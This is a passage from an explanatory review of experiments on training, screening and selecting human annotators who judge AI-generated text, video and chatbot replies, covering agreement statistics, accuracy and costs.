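| Paired examples | $2.25 | 53% | 56% | 52% | 51% | 0.06 to 0.08 |

Only training with single examples produced a statistically significant gain in accuracy, and only when results for stories, news and recipes were pooled. The examples improved accuracy most on stories, by 8.6 percentage points. Clark and colleagues suggest that the examples may have corrected a belief that machines can't be creative.

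Examples changed how workers judged texts more than they improved accuracy. The share of reasons that concerned content doubled to 50%, and workers called fewer texts human. "Definitely" answers rose from about 50% to about 65%, while accuracy rose by only five points. Anyone who gave extra weight to the confident answers would have relied on an increase in confidence that was mostly unjustified.

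The examples added 50 cents per worker, which came to 10 cents per judgment because each worker judged only five passages. If each worker had judged 100 passages, the same training would have cost half a cent per judgment. Spending the money on more annotators per item, as teams often do, would have achieved little here, because a majority vote among people who are guessing is no more accurate than a single guess.

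The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of training. The untrained workers did the task in an earlier run than the trained workers, so some of the difference between the groups could come from who signed up each time. The training was also very brief, with only three practice passages. The researchers think long-term evaluators with extended training might do better. They also tried to have workers rewrite machine text to sound more human, but fewer than 30% stayed with the task, and the researchers rejected more than half of the submissions.

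The accuracy figures are dated because they involve GPT-3, but ordinary readers still struggle to recognize machine-written text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025), non-experts performed at about chance on 60 articles, half of them machine-written. Five frequent users of language models were highly accurate without any special training, so people can evidently learn the skill.

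### Feedback after every answer

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized experiment that gave people more practice. 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of passages of about 100 words, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4o, that continued the same text. Each participant judged 17 pairs, plus three attention checks. As in Clark's practice examples, one group guessed and then learned the answer, but it got no explanations and the feedback continued throughout. A randomly chosen comparison group saw its results only at the end.

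Participants with feedback were right 65.1% of the time, and those without it 55.4%. The 95% confidence intervals, 62.4% to 67.8% and 52.0% to 58.7%, do not overlap. Neither figure is comparable with Clark's, because a pair is probably easier to judge than a single passage. In the feedback group, the odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% with each trial, or roughly 2.7-fold over 20 trials. Since 65.1% is an average over the whole session, it probably understates how well this group was doing by the end. The group without feedback showed no measurable improvement.

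Much of the benefit seems to have come from dropping bad rules of thumb. Participants tended to assume that a human had written the more readable passage. Without feedback, the odds of a correct answer were 7.9 times as high when this assumption was true as when it was false. With feedback, the factor was 3.4, which suggests that participants relied less on the assumption. Feedback also helped them judge when they were right. Participants without feedback did worst when they were most confident, answering incorrectly more than half the time at the top of the confidence scale.

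What the annotators learned may not apply to other models or prompts, because all the machine passages came from one model with one prompt. The method also requires items with known answers, or at least trustworthy reference labels. When the rail company asks which of two correct replies is friendlier, no one can tell Ana more than that others disagree with her, because there is no known answer to check hers against.

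### Choosing the better video

In *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024) had five models each generate a video for each of 200 prompts. Comparing every two models on every prompt gave 2,000 pairs of videos, and a random 200 of these served as a pilot. For each pair, annotators chose the better video on six criteria, including text alignment (how well the video matched the prompt), temporal quality (how steady it stayed over time) and ethical robustness (how fair and inoffensive its content was).

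Five untrained annotators, recruited through the researchers' laboratories, saw a one-sentence question for each criterion. Five trained annotators first studied detailed guidance that broke each criterion into two or three aspects and worked through an example of each. For motion quality, the aspects were whether the movement was fluid and whether there was enough of it. With only the one-sentence question, one annotator may reward a smooth clip with little movement and another may mark it down.

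The third group was 76 crowd workers with Amazon's "Master" status, who received the same training and earned $0.05 per task. Five of them judged each pair. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha within each group and for mixtures of laboratory annotators and crowd workers.

| Criterion | Untrained | Trained | Untrained mixed with crowd | Trained mixed with crowd | Crowd only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
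| Video quality | 0.224 | 0.339 | 0.185 | 0.411 | 0.451 |
| Temporal quality | 0.178 | 0.288 | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.369 |
| Motion quality | 0.164 | 0.321 | 0.088 | 0.338 | 0.249 |
| Text alignment | 0.145 | 0.236 | 0.069 | 0.327 | 0.366 |
| Ethical robustness | 0.055 | 0.107 | −0.057 | 0.100 | 0.177 |
| Overall preference | 0.195 | 0.284 | 0.167 | 0.281 | 0.297 |

The trained group agreed better on all six criteria, and its alpha for motion quality was nearly double the other group's. But none of its alphas reached 0.35, about half of the 0.667 that Krippendorff sets as the minimum for tentative conclusions. Alpha for ethical robustness stayed close to zero. Annotators probably disagreed about what is offensive as well as about what the question meant, and examples mainly help clarify the question.

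Training also changed how annotators ranked the five models. The trained group's rankings matched the crowd workers' on every criterion, while the untrained group's matched only on video quality. The commercial model Gen2 came first on all six criteria in all three groups, so a team that only wanted to find the best model could have skipped the training. But on text alignment, untrained annotators ranked Videocrafter2 second and Latte fourth, while trained annotators ranked Latte second and Videocrafter2 last.

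It is unclear how much of this the training caused. Zhang and colleagues refer to annotators "pre-training" and "post-training" but don't say whether these were the same five people. If they were, they had already judged the same videos once, and practice or memory could have raised their agreement. If they were different people, the trained five may have been more careful or more alike to begin with. Six of the authors, including the one who designed the criteria, took part in the annotation, but they don't say in which group. People who have written or discussed a definition together may share an understanding of it that an outsider wouldn't get from the written guidelines.

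The small groups add to this uncertainty. With 2,000 pairs, the alphas are quite precise for these particular annotators, but the effect of training has to be estimated across people, and only five laboratory annotators were trained. A group of five contains ten pairs of annotators, and each person belongs to four of them. If four people agree at an alpha of 0.32 and the fifth clicks at random, the group's alpha falls to about 0.19. One careless annotator could account for most of the difference on motion quality. The gains on the other criteria are weak confirmation, because the same people judged every criterion.

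The match with the crowd workers is the better evidence, because five laboratory annotators and 76 crowd workers are less likely to have converged by accident, and both groups received the written training. But no untrained crowd workers judged the videos, so it isn't clear how much of the convergence would have happened anyway. The experiment makes it plausible that detailed definitions and examples help a group interpret vague criteria the same way, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in another group of five.

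### Why the results differ

Workers in Clark's experiment had to judge whether GPT-3 or a person wrote a passage. That question has a factual answer, which annotators can't find just by agreeing on the instructions. The trainers had to teach them which features distinguish GPT-3's writing from a person's, and those features were faint and unreliable. "Motion quality", by contrast, means little until somebody defines it. Learning the definition is a large part of learning the task, so training can raise agreement simply by telling annotators to look at the same things.

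Accuracy and agreement are related, but the relationship is loose. Suppose a yes-or-no question has equally many items of each kind, and two annotators each answer correctly with probability p. If their errors are independent, they match when both are right or both are wrong. Chance agreement is one half, so

κ = (p² + (1 − p)² − ½) / ½ = (2p − 1)²

Kappa is only 0.01 at 55% accuracy. It is 0.09 at 65%, the level that Milička's participants reached with feedback, and 0.64 at 90%. If people start near chance, a gain of ten percentage points in accuracy may therefore raise kappa very little, and a team that measured only agreement might conclude that the training had failed.

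Clark and colleagues report that higher agreement did not go with higher accuracy. For example, among the workers who judged GPT-3 passages, those who read the instructions and judged stories had the highest alpha in the experiment, 0.11, but were right only 50% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the expected alpha at that accuracy would have been zero. Most likely, these workers relied on the same cue, which was wrong as often as it was right.

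This matters for the video experiment because Zhang and colleagues treat the rise in alpha as a rise in quality. That inference holds only if the guidelines direct annotators to the right things. One could test the guidelines by checking whether the trained annotators' choices predict what ordinary viewers prefer to watch. The overall preference criterion doesn't provide this check, because the guidance told annotators to base their preference partly on the other five criteria.

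### Frame-of-reference training

Personnel psychologists faced the same problem with managers who rate employees. Their early remedy was error training, which warns raters about common mistakes such as leniency (scoring everybody too high) and halo (letting a general impression influence every score). Halo occurs, for example, when a chatbot gets extra marks for factual accuracy because its tone is polite. In 1981 Bernardin and Buckley proposed an alternative, frame-of-reference training, which teaches raters a common standard for good, average and poor performance.

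In the rail company example, the trainer hands out the 1-to-5 helpfulness scale, reads each score's definition aloud and describes typical answers at different levels. Ana, Ben and Carla then score a practice answer on their own. The trainer writes their scores on a board, and they discuss the differences. Finally, the trainer reveals a target score that experts agreed on beforehand and explains why the answer deserves it. In the original setting, trainees watch a videotaped employee or manager instead, and a session may last about 45 minutes. The main difference from an ordinary calibration round is the target score, which can show that the whole group is wrong.

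Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, tested error training against accuracy training, which resembles the frame-of-reference method. She randomly assigned 108 people to one of the two trainings, to both or to none, and had them rate people on videotape. Accuracy training made ratings more accurate and less lenient. Error training reduced halo but had no effect on accuracy, and people who received both trainings were less accurate than those who received only accuracy training. A plausible reason is that raters who are trying to avoid halo spread out their scores even when the person is good at everything. Telling annotators to use the whole scale could have the same effect.

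Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 meta-analysis, *Rater training for performance appraisal*, compared error training and frame-of-reference training with two other methods, familiarizing raters with the dimensions of the scale and teaching them to observe behavior closely. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* gives their effect sizes for observation training as 0.77 for rating accuracy and 0.49 for observation accuracy, but notes that few studies exist. An effect size here is the difference between the average trained and untrained rater, divided by the standard deviation among raters. At 0.77, the average trained rater does better than about 78% of untrained ones. The examples in Clark's experiment had an effect of 0.25, which corresponds to about 60%.

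*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) covered more than four times as many studies and confirmed that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy. The size of the benefit depends on the measure of accuracy. Borman's differential accuracy, one of the measures that improved most, is based on how well a rater's scores on each dimension follow the differences between the people rated, so a rater who is one point too strict with everybody can still do well on it. This is encouraging for model comparisons, which also depend more on differences than on absolute scores.

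Accuracy here again means closeness to experts' scores, so the training can pass on the experts' mistakes. There is also some doubt about which parts of the training improve accuracy. The experiment in *Rater training*, from the *International Journal of Selection and Assessment*, tested explanations of the standard separately from practice ratings and feedback on them. Repeated practice improved accuracy, and feedback increased the benefit. The explanations improved agreement between raters but did not make them more accurate than a control group. A team that measured only agreement would therefore have wrongly credited the explanations with improving accuracy.

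Training for medical examiners resembles calibration rounds, but one study of it had less encouraging results. The review *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* describes this study, in which Weitz and colleagues had 21 physicians score videos of 242 students carrying out a physical examination. Some of the physicians had attended a 90-minute workshop, where they scored four videos and discussed them as a group. They scored more strictly than the untrained physicians, but their scores were no closer to the expert panel's. If the rail company's training had the same effect, every chatbot would get a lower average score, and the company would know no better which answers are good. It also couldn't compare scores from before and after the training.

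### Instructions, examples, feedback and discussion

Written instructions cost the least, since they need no extra judgments, but annotators can skip them. In Clark's experiment, instructions raised accuracy by two points, which was not statistically significant. They may help more with criteria that need a definition, as in the video experiment, but the trained annotators there also received examples, and nobody tested instructions and examples separately.

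Examples show annotators what a standard looks like in practice. In Clark's experiment, each example came with a guess, an answer and an explanation, so it already contained some feedback. Adding a contrasting passage to each one cost another 50 cents per worker and did not help further. The paired examples might have been more useful with longer practice, though nothing in the results suggests this.

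Feedback has the best experimental support. It raised accuracy in the Czech experiment and strengthened the effect of practice in *Rater training*. The drawback is that it requires reference labels. A team with access to experts can produce them for a calibration set of 30 answers, but feedback from a careless expert would train everybody to repeat that expert's mistakes.

Teams seem to rely on discussion more than any other part of calibration, but it has the weakest support from controlled experiments. Frame-of-reference training includes discussion, but always together with a target score. The physicians' workshop is the closest to a test of scoring plus discussion, and it did not improve accuracy. Discussion may still be worthwhile because it exposes gaps in the guidelines. If someone writes down the new rules, annotators who missed the meeting can benefit too.

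In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three annotators scored the same five voice-assistant conversations on eight dimensions, met with a moderator to settle their disagreements, and then scored 209 recordings. The procedure is sensible, but without a second panel that skipped the meeting, nobody can tell how much the meeting contributed. The group also kept only informal notes of its decisions and left the written scale unchanged, so a new annotator could not easily recover what the three had agreed.

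More training is not clearly better either. The review *Rater Training in Medical Education* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 44 surgeons to a short or a longer version of frame-of-reference training. Those given the longer version matched the expert scores 88% of the time, against 80% for the short version. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment may have been too small to detect a real benefit. In another experiment in the same review, eight surgeons rated a knot-tying exercise, and some of them received error training by video. Reliability was 0.71 with training and 0.80 without it, so the experiment gives no evidence that training helped, though it had too few raters to show that training did harm.

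Randomized experiments on training people to judge language-model outputs were still scarce in 2025 and 2026. The Czech experiment is an exception, but it covers judgments of who wrote a text rather than how good an answer is. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), eight annotators worked from brief instructions, while an automated judge had a detailed scale with examples. On the 30 items that at least two people had labeled, alpha was only 0.144. The researchers list the difference in instructions and errors by the model as possible reasons for the disagreements. Giving a random half of the annotators the automated judge's full guidelines would have directly tested whether the instructions mattered.

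Such a test need not be expensive. A team that plans to train ten annotators anyway could train five first, have all ten judge the same new batch, and then train the other five. The test would add only a delay and perhaps some judgments to redo. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but several teams could combine their results.

It is also unclear how long the effects of training last. Clark's workers judged their five passages immediately after the training, and the Czech participants received feedback until the last pair, so neither experiment shows how much people retain over time. The physicians attended their workshop four days before they scored the students, and its one visible effect, greater strictness, was still present then.

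## Studies of screening and expertise

A team can also raise agreement without changing how anyone judges, by giving many candidates a qualification test and keeping only those whose answers match what it wants. The rail company would look for someone who already marks down half-answered questions instead of retraining Ben. Most tests begin with instructions and examples, so the people who pass have also had some training, which makes the effects of selection and training hard to separate.

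### A two-stage test for crowd workers

In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2022) looked for Mechanical Turk workers who could judge machine-written summaries. They admitted only workers in the United States with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%.

The qualification test began with definitions of six yes-or-no criteria, such as whether everything in the summary appears in the article, with good and bad examples of each. Workers restated the instructions in their own words and then judged three summaries, and the researchers compared these judgments with their own. The last summary included an attention check, a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and pick particular answers. Of 200 workers, 62 failed this check, 112 made more than one mistake in their judgments, and the other 26 passed the test.

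The next stage was an endurance test of about an hour, in which workers rated 40 summaries from 1 to 10 on how well they captured the important points. There were no right answers, and anyone who finished passed. Of the 26 workers, seven never started, seven gave up partway and 12 finished. The test therefore selected for stamina and willingness, which matter in a long project but aren't the same as judgment. One of the 12 submitted most scores faster than a person could read the article. Excluding that worker raised the group's Krippendorff's alpha from 0.396 to 0.454.

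The researchers then gave the 12 a new task, to score from 1 to 5 how much of the information in one summary also appeared in another. Eight finished it within a week. The table compares them with 276 workers who had not taken the tests and with eight from CloudResearch, a company that supplies vetted workers.

| Group | Alpha | Tasks covered (of 30) | Workers per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscreened | 0.080 | 30 | 20 |
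| Unscreened, lenient filter afterwards | 0.380 | 30 | 2.4 |
| Unscreened, strict filter afterwards | 0.754 | 18 | 1.2 |
| CloudResearch | 0.513 | 30 | 8 |
| Screened in two stages | 0.534 | 30 | 8 |

The filter was MACE, a statistical method that estimates each worker's reliability from the answers alone. Its strict setting gives the highest alpha in the table but leaves 12 tasks with no judgments. The comparison also favors MACE, because it chose workers using the same answers on which the researchers then measured agreement, whereas the screened workers' agreement was measured on a new task. Among simpler methods, dropping workers who read too fast or completed fewer than three tasks left alpha almost unchanged, and taking the median of groups of five raised it only to 0.188.

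The gap between 0.080 and 0.534 is too large to dismiss, but selection may not explain all of it. The screened workers had read detailed definitions, practiced for an hour and completed all 30 tasks, while the unscreened workers completed about two each. Much of the benefit may also come from the attention check, the cheapest part of the procedure. In the qualification test, alpha averaged 0.25 among all workers and 0.41 without those who had failed the check.

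### What a retained annotator costs

Suppose the first test costs c₁ per candidate and a share p₁ pass it, and the second costs c₂ and a share p₂ pass. Each retained annotator then costs

c₁ / (p₁ × p₂) + c₂ / p₂

Zhang and colleagues put the cost per worker, including platform fees, at $1.40 for the qualification test and $9 for the endurance test. The pass rates were 13% and 46%, so each retained annotator cost about $43 ($23 for qualification tests and $20 for endurance tests), and all 12 cost $514. Counting only the eight who finished the main task, the cost was $64 per annotator.

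These prices depend on very low pay. The qualification test paid $1, or $2 an hour by the paper's own calculation, while the endurance test paid $7.50 an hour. The lower rate is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that all the experiments followed fair-wage standards. The 174 workers who failed the first test earned only that $1. If that test had also paid $7.50 an hour, a retained annotator would have cost about $107.

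Screening can still be cheaper than filtering out bad judgments afterwards. The paper estimates that the main task costs $27 per worker with the screened pool and $175 with the lenient filter, because the filter discards most of the judgments the team has paid for. The $27 appears to exclude the $64 for recruitment. Including it gives $91, about half the cost with the filter, and a team that reuses the pool pays the $64 only once.

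A screening test can have a low pass rate even if most of the workers it rejects are competent. If a test has 18 independent yes-or-no questions and allows one mistake, someone who is right 90% of the time has a 45% chance of passing, and someone who is right 80% of the time has a 10% chance. The test favors the better annotator but still rejects more than half of the good ones. A longer test would separate stronger and weaker annotators better but cost more per candidate.

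### Agreement with experts

The screened workers agreed with each other far better than with experts. On 50 randomly chosen judgments, the rank correlation between their median scores and the experts' was only 0.03, though the 95% interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true correlation could still be fairly strong. Some individual scores were odd, however. In one pair of summaries, the first read, "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight," and the second was about chief executives who rarely speak in public. The screened workers gave a median score of 5, meaning complete coverage, for how much of the first appeared in the second, while the experts gave 1.

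Zhang and colleagues conclude that their procedure needs an additional check of correctness. Part of the problem may be that the qualification test differed from the main task. To qualify, workers had to match the researchers' answers to yes-or-no questions about a summary and its article, whereas in the main task they compared two summaries on a five-point scale. A test made of items from the main task would at least measure the skill that task requires.

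### Professional translators and crowd ratings

Teams can also select people by profession. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) re-evaluated translations from WMT 2020, an annual machine translation competition. Professional translators marked each error and its severity, and the researchers converted the marks into penalty points.

The professionals' rankings differed drastically from the competition's. For Chinese to English, the competition's crowd workers had ranked a human translation last, behind eight machine systems, while the professionals ranked it first. One system, DiDi_NLP, fell from second of the nine to eighth. For English to German, where the competition had used researchers and translators, a human paraphrase rose from tenth to third. Freitag and colleagues suspect that less expert raters prefer literal translations, which are easier to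 check.

However, both the raters and the method had changed. The competition's crowd workers compared each translation with an English reference, while the professionals worked from the Chinese source. To separate the two effects, the researchers also had crowd workers and a second group of professionals rate the same translations on a plain scale from 0 to 6. The table uses the published rankings to show how many pairs of systems each group put in the same order as the professionals who marked errors. Random rankings would match on about half of the pairs.

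| Ratings | English to German | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Original competition | 29 of 45 | 18 of 36 |
| Crowd workers, 0–6 scale | 41 of 45 | 27 of 45 |
| Professionals, 0–6 scale | 44 of 45 | 44 of 45 |

The two groups of professionals had no members in common and used different methods, yet they produced nearly identical rankings. For Chinese, expertise therefore seems to have mattered more than error marking. The German result is weaker evidence for the value of expertise, since crowd workers who used a simple scale and saw the whole document came much closer to the professionals than the competition's researchers and translators had. The crowd workers were also at a disadvantage, because each passage got only one crowd rating but three professional ones.

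### English teachers and crowd workers

Crowd platforms let a team filter workers by approval rate, experience and country. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, tested these filters on 200 short stories by human authors. Alpha for coherence was 0.02 with no filter and 0.14 with all of them. They then repeated the strictest version with new workers on two other days and got −0.03 and 0.13. The apparent gain from filtering is therefore smaller than the difference between two days with identical filters. Across the experiments, about 42% of the ratings came from workers who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a task.

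Three English teachers rated the same stories and, a week later, 200 stories by GPT-2. The table gives average scores out of 5. In the first row, different workers rated each kind of story, and the ranges cover the three days.

| Raters | Coherence, human | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance, human | Relevance, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, separate groups | 3.92–4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.44 |
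| Crowd, side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

The teachers clearly preferred the human stories to GPT-2's, while the separate groups of crowd workers barely did. But crowd workers who saw a human story next to a GPT-2 story showed much of the same preference as the teachers. The teachers had also rated 200 human stories before they saw any of GPT-2's, so some of their advantage may come from having human stories in mind for comparison.

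An agreement threshold would not have separated the teachers from the crowd workers. The teachers' alpha for coherence was 0.14 on the human stories and 0.17 on GPT-2's, about the same as the crowd's on its better days. Despite their profession, the teachers each reported needing 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, whereas most crowd workers rated only one or two.

Expertise was not very expensive here. Three ratings of each of 200 stories cost $144 from the crowd, $187.50 from teachers the researchers knew and $262.50 from teachers they hired through the freelance platform Upwork, or 24, 31 and 44 cents per rating. The Upwork teachers also preferred the stories written by humans. Physicians or lawyers would presumably cost more than teachers.

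### Experts and non-experts on newer models

GPT-2's text was bad enough that any attentive reader could find fault with it. With better models, experts and other readers can prefer different texts even when both read carefully.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked trained writers and three language models from 2024 to imitate well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Twenty-eight writers from graduate writing programs and 516 college-educated general readers compared the passages without knowing their source. When the models worked from a prompt, the odds that a trained writer would choose the machine's passage for quality were about an eighth of the odds for the human's. General readers leaned toward the machine's passage, with odds 1.8 times as high as for the human's. Agreement on quality, measured by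 kappa, was 0.41 among the trained writers and 0.08 among the general readers.

The researchers then trained one model on each author's complete works. After this training, both groups preferred the machine's passages, general readers more strongly. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which appears to use the same data, reports a gap between the groups on quality of 38.7 percentage points before the training and 6.7 after it. The effect of hiring experts therefore depends on the model being tested. The experts' judgments may also reflect their shared schooling, since the trained writers who judged the passages had also written the human ones, though nobody judged their own.

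*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) tabulates other studies with a similar split, in which ordinary readers favored machine-written texts and literary experts favored human-written ones. A team making a product for ordinary readers probably shouldn't call them wrong.

For everyday chatbot answers, the choice of annotators affects verdicts on single items more than model rankings. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, reanalyzed a data set in which two crowd workers and two screened experts had compared each pair of answers. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowd workers agreed with each other and the experts did too, the two groups picked opposite winners 9.2% of the time. The rankings of the six models were still identical. Jha warns against relying much on this result, because switching groups moved the models' win rates by about two percentage points and most of the six were further apart than that.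 He estimates that the same shifts would change the order of at least one model 86% of the time in a ranking of ten, and almost always in a ranking of twenty. The two experts also gave different verdicts from each other on half the pairs in the whole data set.

Experts also struggle with vague questions. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) asked three communication experts 21 questions about 200 conversations in which a person tried to support a partner who described a problem. Median weighted kappa was about 0.77 on whether a reply gave practical advice but 0.29 on whether it conveyed understanding of the person's experience. Crowd workers matched the experts less well overall and mostly found different questions hard.

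Asking people whether they are experts is a poor substitute for testing them. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), annotators decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers who declared expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who did not. Local students, who were not native speakers, were right 80.8% of the time. The paper suggests that the platform's question about expertise didn't make clear that it meant linguistics.

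### Screening for InstructGPT

OpenAI screened the people whose preferences shaped InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes four criteria. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers measured how often these judgments matched their own. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate requests, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt they could recognize sensitive speech. The researchers aimed for 75% agreement on both flagging and ranking and a score of 6 for the written answers, but made the final choice subjectively. They hired about 40 people.

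OpenAI also recruited "held-out" labellers from the same suppliers, who took no screening test and produced no training data. The screened labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and the unscreened ones 77.3%. These figures give no support to the idea that screening made the labellers more consistent. They don't show that it lowered agreement either, since nobody assigned people to the groups at random and the figures are not corrected for chance. OpenAI had mainly wanted people who would notice harmful content, and a group can be good at that without agreeing on which of two harmless answers is better.

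### Whether screening builds in the designers' view

The main objection to all these tests is that the people who write the answer key also decide what counts as good judgment. Suppose the rail company's test has ten questions and a pass mark of 80%, and three of the answers depend on whether an apology improves a reply. If the people who wrote the key find apologies irritating and Ana thinks they help, she fails with 70% even if she gets everything else right. The people who pass will agree with each other, and the company will conclude from their agreement that passengers don't like apologies.

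Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT reflects the preferences of its labellers and of the researchers who instructed them, and that the labellers are clearly not representative of everyone who will use the model. They respond that they aimed to show that a model can learn a specific group's preferences, and did not claim that this was the right group. They add that no model can satisfy everybody, and that when a text affects a minority group, that group's judgments might deserve extra weight.

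The InstructGPT researchers also have some evidence that the labellers' preferences were not peculiar to them. Held-out labellers preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened ones. The researchers also trained models on the preferences of four fifths of the labellers. These models predicted those labellers' preferences correctly 72.4% of the time, and those of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time. But everyone in the second check had passed the screening, and the held-out labellers in the first came from the same suppliers, so the two checks provide little evidence about the wider public.

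Another reply is that many questions have right answers. If the company's records show that refunds take two months, a candidate who accepts "14 days" is mistaken, and rejecting that candidate does not impose anyone's taste. This reply holds only to the extent that the answer key is correct, and designers and outside experts sometimes disagree. In a second data set that Jha examined, the designers of a chatbot benchmark and the experts they recruited picked opposite winners in 8.5% of the cases where each group was unanimous. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) argues that researchers should study experts' disagreements on subjective questions, not just treat them as errors to clean up.

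Screening annotators by their agreement with the majority instead of with an answer key doesn't solve the problem either. In the summary ratings that Narayanan reanalyzed, the crowd workers agreed with each other more (alpha of 0.49) than the experts did before seeing each other's scores (0.41). A team that selected for agreement would have kept the crowd workers, even though their scores were of little use for ranking the systems.

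The most convincing reply is to screen for effort rather than opinions. An attention check or a minimum reading time removes people who aren't doing the work, whatever they think of apologies. If a team also needs to test judgment, it can score only the questions that the written guidelines settle. It can then pay some of the rejected candidates who passed the attention check to judge a sample from the main evaluation. If they rank the chatbots differently from the annotators who were hired, the result depends on whom the team hired.

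## Documented projects that trained annotators in phases

Most teams that train annotators have no comparison group. They train one panel, report how well its members agreed and start the main evaluation. Their reports can't isolate the effect of training, but they cover practical details that experiments tend to leave out, such as how many training rounds a team needed, which annotators it dropped and, occasionally, how much it spent.

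### Seven clinical trainees and two rounds

Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) describe their annotator training in unusual detail in *Towards Understanding and Measuring Cognitive Atrophy in LLM Behaviour*. They studied whether chatbots that offer emotional support let users reflect and decide for themselves or do the reflecting and deciding for them. Five language models replied to clients' messages from real counseling conversations.

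Three clinical experts wrote a coding scheme with 20 parts. Five parts describe the client's message (for example, whether the client is asking for a solution), ten grade the reply (for example, how directive it is), and five are yes-or-no warnings, such as whether the reply endorses a harmful thought. The experts also agreed on reference labels. Seven graduate students in clinical psychology learned the scheme from an orientation, a manual and practice coding. They then each coded the same small sample alone, attended a workshop on their disagreements and coded a second sample. The table shows how often each trainee matched the experts' labels.

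| Trainee | Round 1 | Round 2 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 81.2% | 82.8% | +1.6 |
| R2 | 76.6% | 80.2% | +3.6 |
| R3 | 72.7% | 78.7% | +6.0 |
| R4 | 75.6% | 76.4% | +0.8 |
| R5 | 70.8% | 78.6% | +7.8 |
| R6 | 68.3% | 76.1% | +7.8 |
| R7 (dropped) | 69.9% | 69.0% | −0.9 |
| Average of all seven | 73.6% | 77.4% | +3.8 |
| Average of the six who stayed | 74.2% | 78.8% | +4.6 |

The researchers dropped R7, who had the lowest score overall and was the only trainee whose score fell. This raised the panel's second-round average from 77.4% to 78.8% without changing anybody's judgment.

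The matching rule was fairly lenient, counting certain neighboring scores as the same on six of the 20 parts. If only identical scores count as matches, average agreement between pairs of the six remaining trainees falls from 75.6% to 69.3%. Weighted kappa against the reference labels averaged 0.67 for the clients' messages and 0.66 for the replies. Badawi and colleagues report it only for the second round, so the gain in agreement after correcting for chance is unknown.

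The trainees almost certainly scored five messages in the first round and five others in the second, although the paper's descriptions are inconsistent. The main text describes a single shared set of ten messages, which sounds as if the trainees saw the same items twice, but the appendix refers to different sets for the two rounds. The arithmetic supports the appendix. Each message has five replies and so produces 5 + 15 × 5 = 80 scores, and a trainee gave at most 400 scores per round, which is five messages' worth. The paper also reports 400 coded replies in the whole exercise, which matches ten messages with five replies each, coded once by each of seven trainees and once by the experts. One table caption implies ten messages in the second round alone, but that doesn't fit these counts.

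Using new messages rules out memory as an explanation, but the second five messages may have been easier. The 400 scores per trainee are also weaker evidence than they seem, because one unusually clear message would affect 80 of them.

The size of the gain is also uncertain because a second table in the appendix, on how stable the choice of trainees was, gives lower second-round scores for all six who stayed. The scores are 1.2 points lower for five of them and 4.6 points lower for R1. A breakdown by type of question adds up to the same lower scores. By these scores, the six averaged 77.0% and gained 2.8 points rather than 4.6, and R1 got worse.

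### What the training cost

Badawi and colleagues also published their human costs:

| Phase | Hours | Cost | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert calibration and writing the manual | 40 | $2,500 | $62.50 |
| Onboarding and workshops | 15 | $1,500 | $100 |
| Main evaluation | 163 | $6,528 | $40 |
| Total | 218 | $10,528 | $48 |

The team spent $4,000, or 38% of the money, and 25% of the hours on preparation before the main evaluation began. The main evaluation produced 4,924 judgments, each one trainee's coding of one reply. A judgment cost an average of $1.33 counting only the main phase, or $2.14 with the preparation included.

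For n judgments under the same conditions, the cost of each would be

$1.33 + $4,000 / n

A project with 1,000 judgments would cost $5.33 per judgment, and one with 20,000 would cost $1.53. A team that can reuse an existing manual would also save most of the $2,500.

Teaching the trainees took $1,500 of the $4,000. That $1,500 was 14% of the total budget and would have bought about 1,130 more judgments. The main evaluation covered 4,100 replies with 4,924 judgments, so at least 80% of the replies had a single reviewer. The extra judgments could have given about a third of those replies a second reviewer. Training was probably the better purchase, because when nobody checks a reviewer's work, the result depends on how well that reviewer understood the scheme.

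The 15 hours for onboarding and workshops look too low, however. A judgment in the main evaluation took about two minutes. At that pace, the trainees' 350 trial judgments would have taken nearly 12 hours, leaving each of the seven about half an hour for the orientation, the manual and the workshops. The 15 hours may be the length of the sessions rather than the combined time of everyone involved. If so, preparation took more than 25% of the hours.

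### Other ways to run the trial rounds

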